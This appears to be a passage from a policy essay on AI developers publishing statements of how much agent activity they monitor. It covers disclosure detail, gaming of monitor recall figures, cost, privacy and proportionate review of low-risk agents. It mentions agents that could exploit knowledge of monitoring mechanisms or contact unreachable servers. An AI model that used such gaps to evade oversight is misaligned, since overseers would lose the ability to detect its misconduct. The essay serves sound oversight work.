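This is a good reason to be careful about detail. A company can publish its monitoring rates, since knowing that it monitors 84% of its tokens hardly helps an agent. It can give the mechanisms only to assessors, because knowing which setting switches the monitoring off would help an agent a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues would also allow confidential reports to government. The breakdown by deployment type is a harder case because it helps both readers and agents. A company with one very weak category might reasonably fix it before publishing. But secrecy offers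 limited protection against an agent inside the company that can read the monitoring code.

### Could a company game the figures?

A company can overstate its monitor's recall without inventing any data, either by redefining the denominator or by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a certain kind of seeded case on average, and the company tests it on ten batches of 50. By chance alone, the best batch will typically come out at around 88%, and the company could publish only that one. Choosing an easy kind of case could inflate the figure far more.

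An outside assessor can prevent much of this gaming by writing some of the test cases, keeping them secret and fixing the number of tests in advance. The company could still tune its monitor to the types of misconduct it expects in the test, so the assessor would have to keep changing which types it includes. A claim of "strong visibility" commits the company to nothing, so the company can make it without gaming any test.

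### Money and privacy

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which makes wide coverage a serious expense. Charnock and colleagues note that developers often save their strongest monitors for riskier work, so a coverage statement can give a separate figure for each type of monitor.

Privacy is a stronger objection when agents work for customers. Anthropic has said that having people review traffic its classifiers didn't flag could raise privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI use. It partly addresses this by having AI summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so people can look for patterns without reading everything. The summaries may leave out details a reviewer needs. Transcripts of internal coding agents raise fewer privacy concerns, though they can still contain employees' messages or customers' data.

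Several rows of the statement require very little reading, and those based on bills and keys don't require anyone to open a transcript. Reading the random sample takes 25 hours at five minutes per transcript and exposes 300 transcripts out of a million.

### Does low-risk work need full coverage?

Overseers probably don't need to review a large share of every system's activity. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight should be in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. An agent that tidies meeting notes and has no access to the internet or to other systems can do little damage, and a company that reads all its transcripts is probably neglecting something more important. The company could report that it reviews 2% of this agent's transcripts and explain why.

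The company has to decide what counts as low-risk and may get this wrong, as OpenAI did when it thought isolation would contain its security tests. Reading a small random sample of low-risk transcripts takes little effort and can help catch such mistakes. If staff read 60 randomly chosen transcripts from the note-taking agent each month and find nothing wrong all year, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the share of bad transcripts, provided the readers would have recognised one. If they find the agent sending messages to a server it shouldn't be able to reach, the company can move the agent into the high-risk group.
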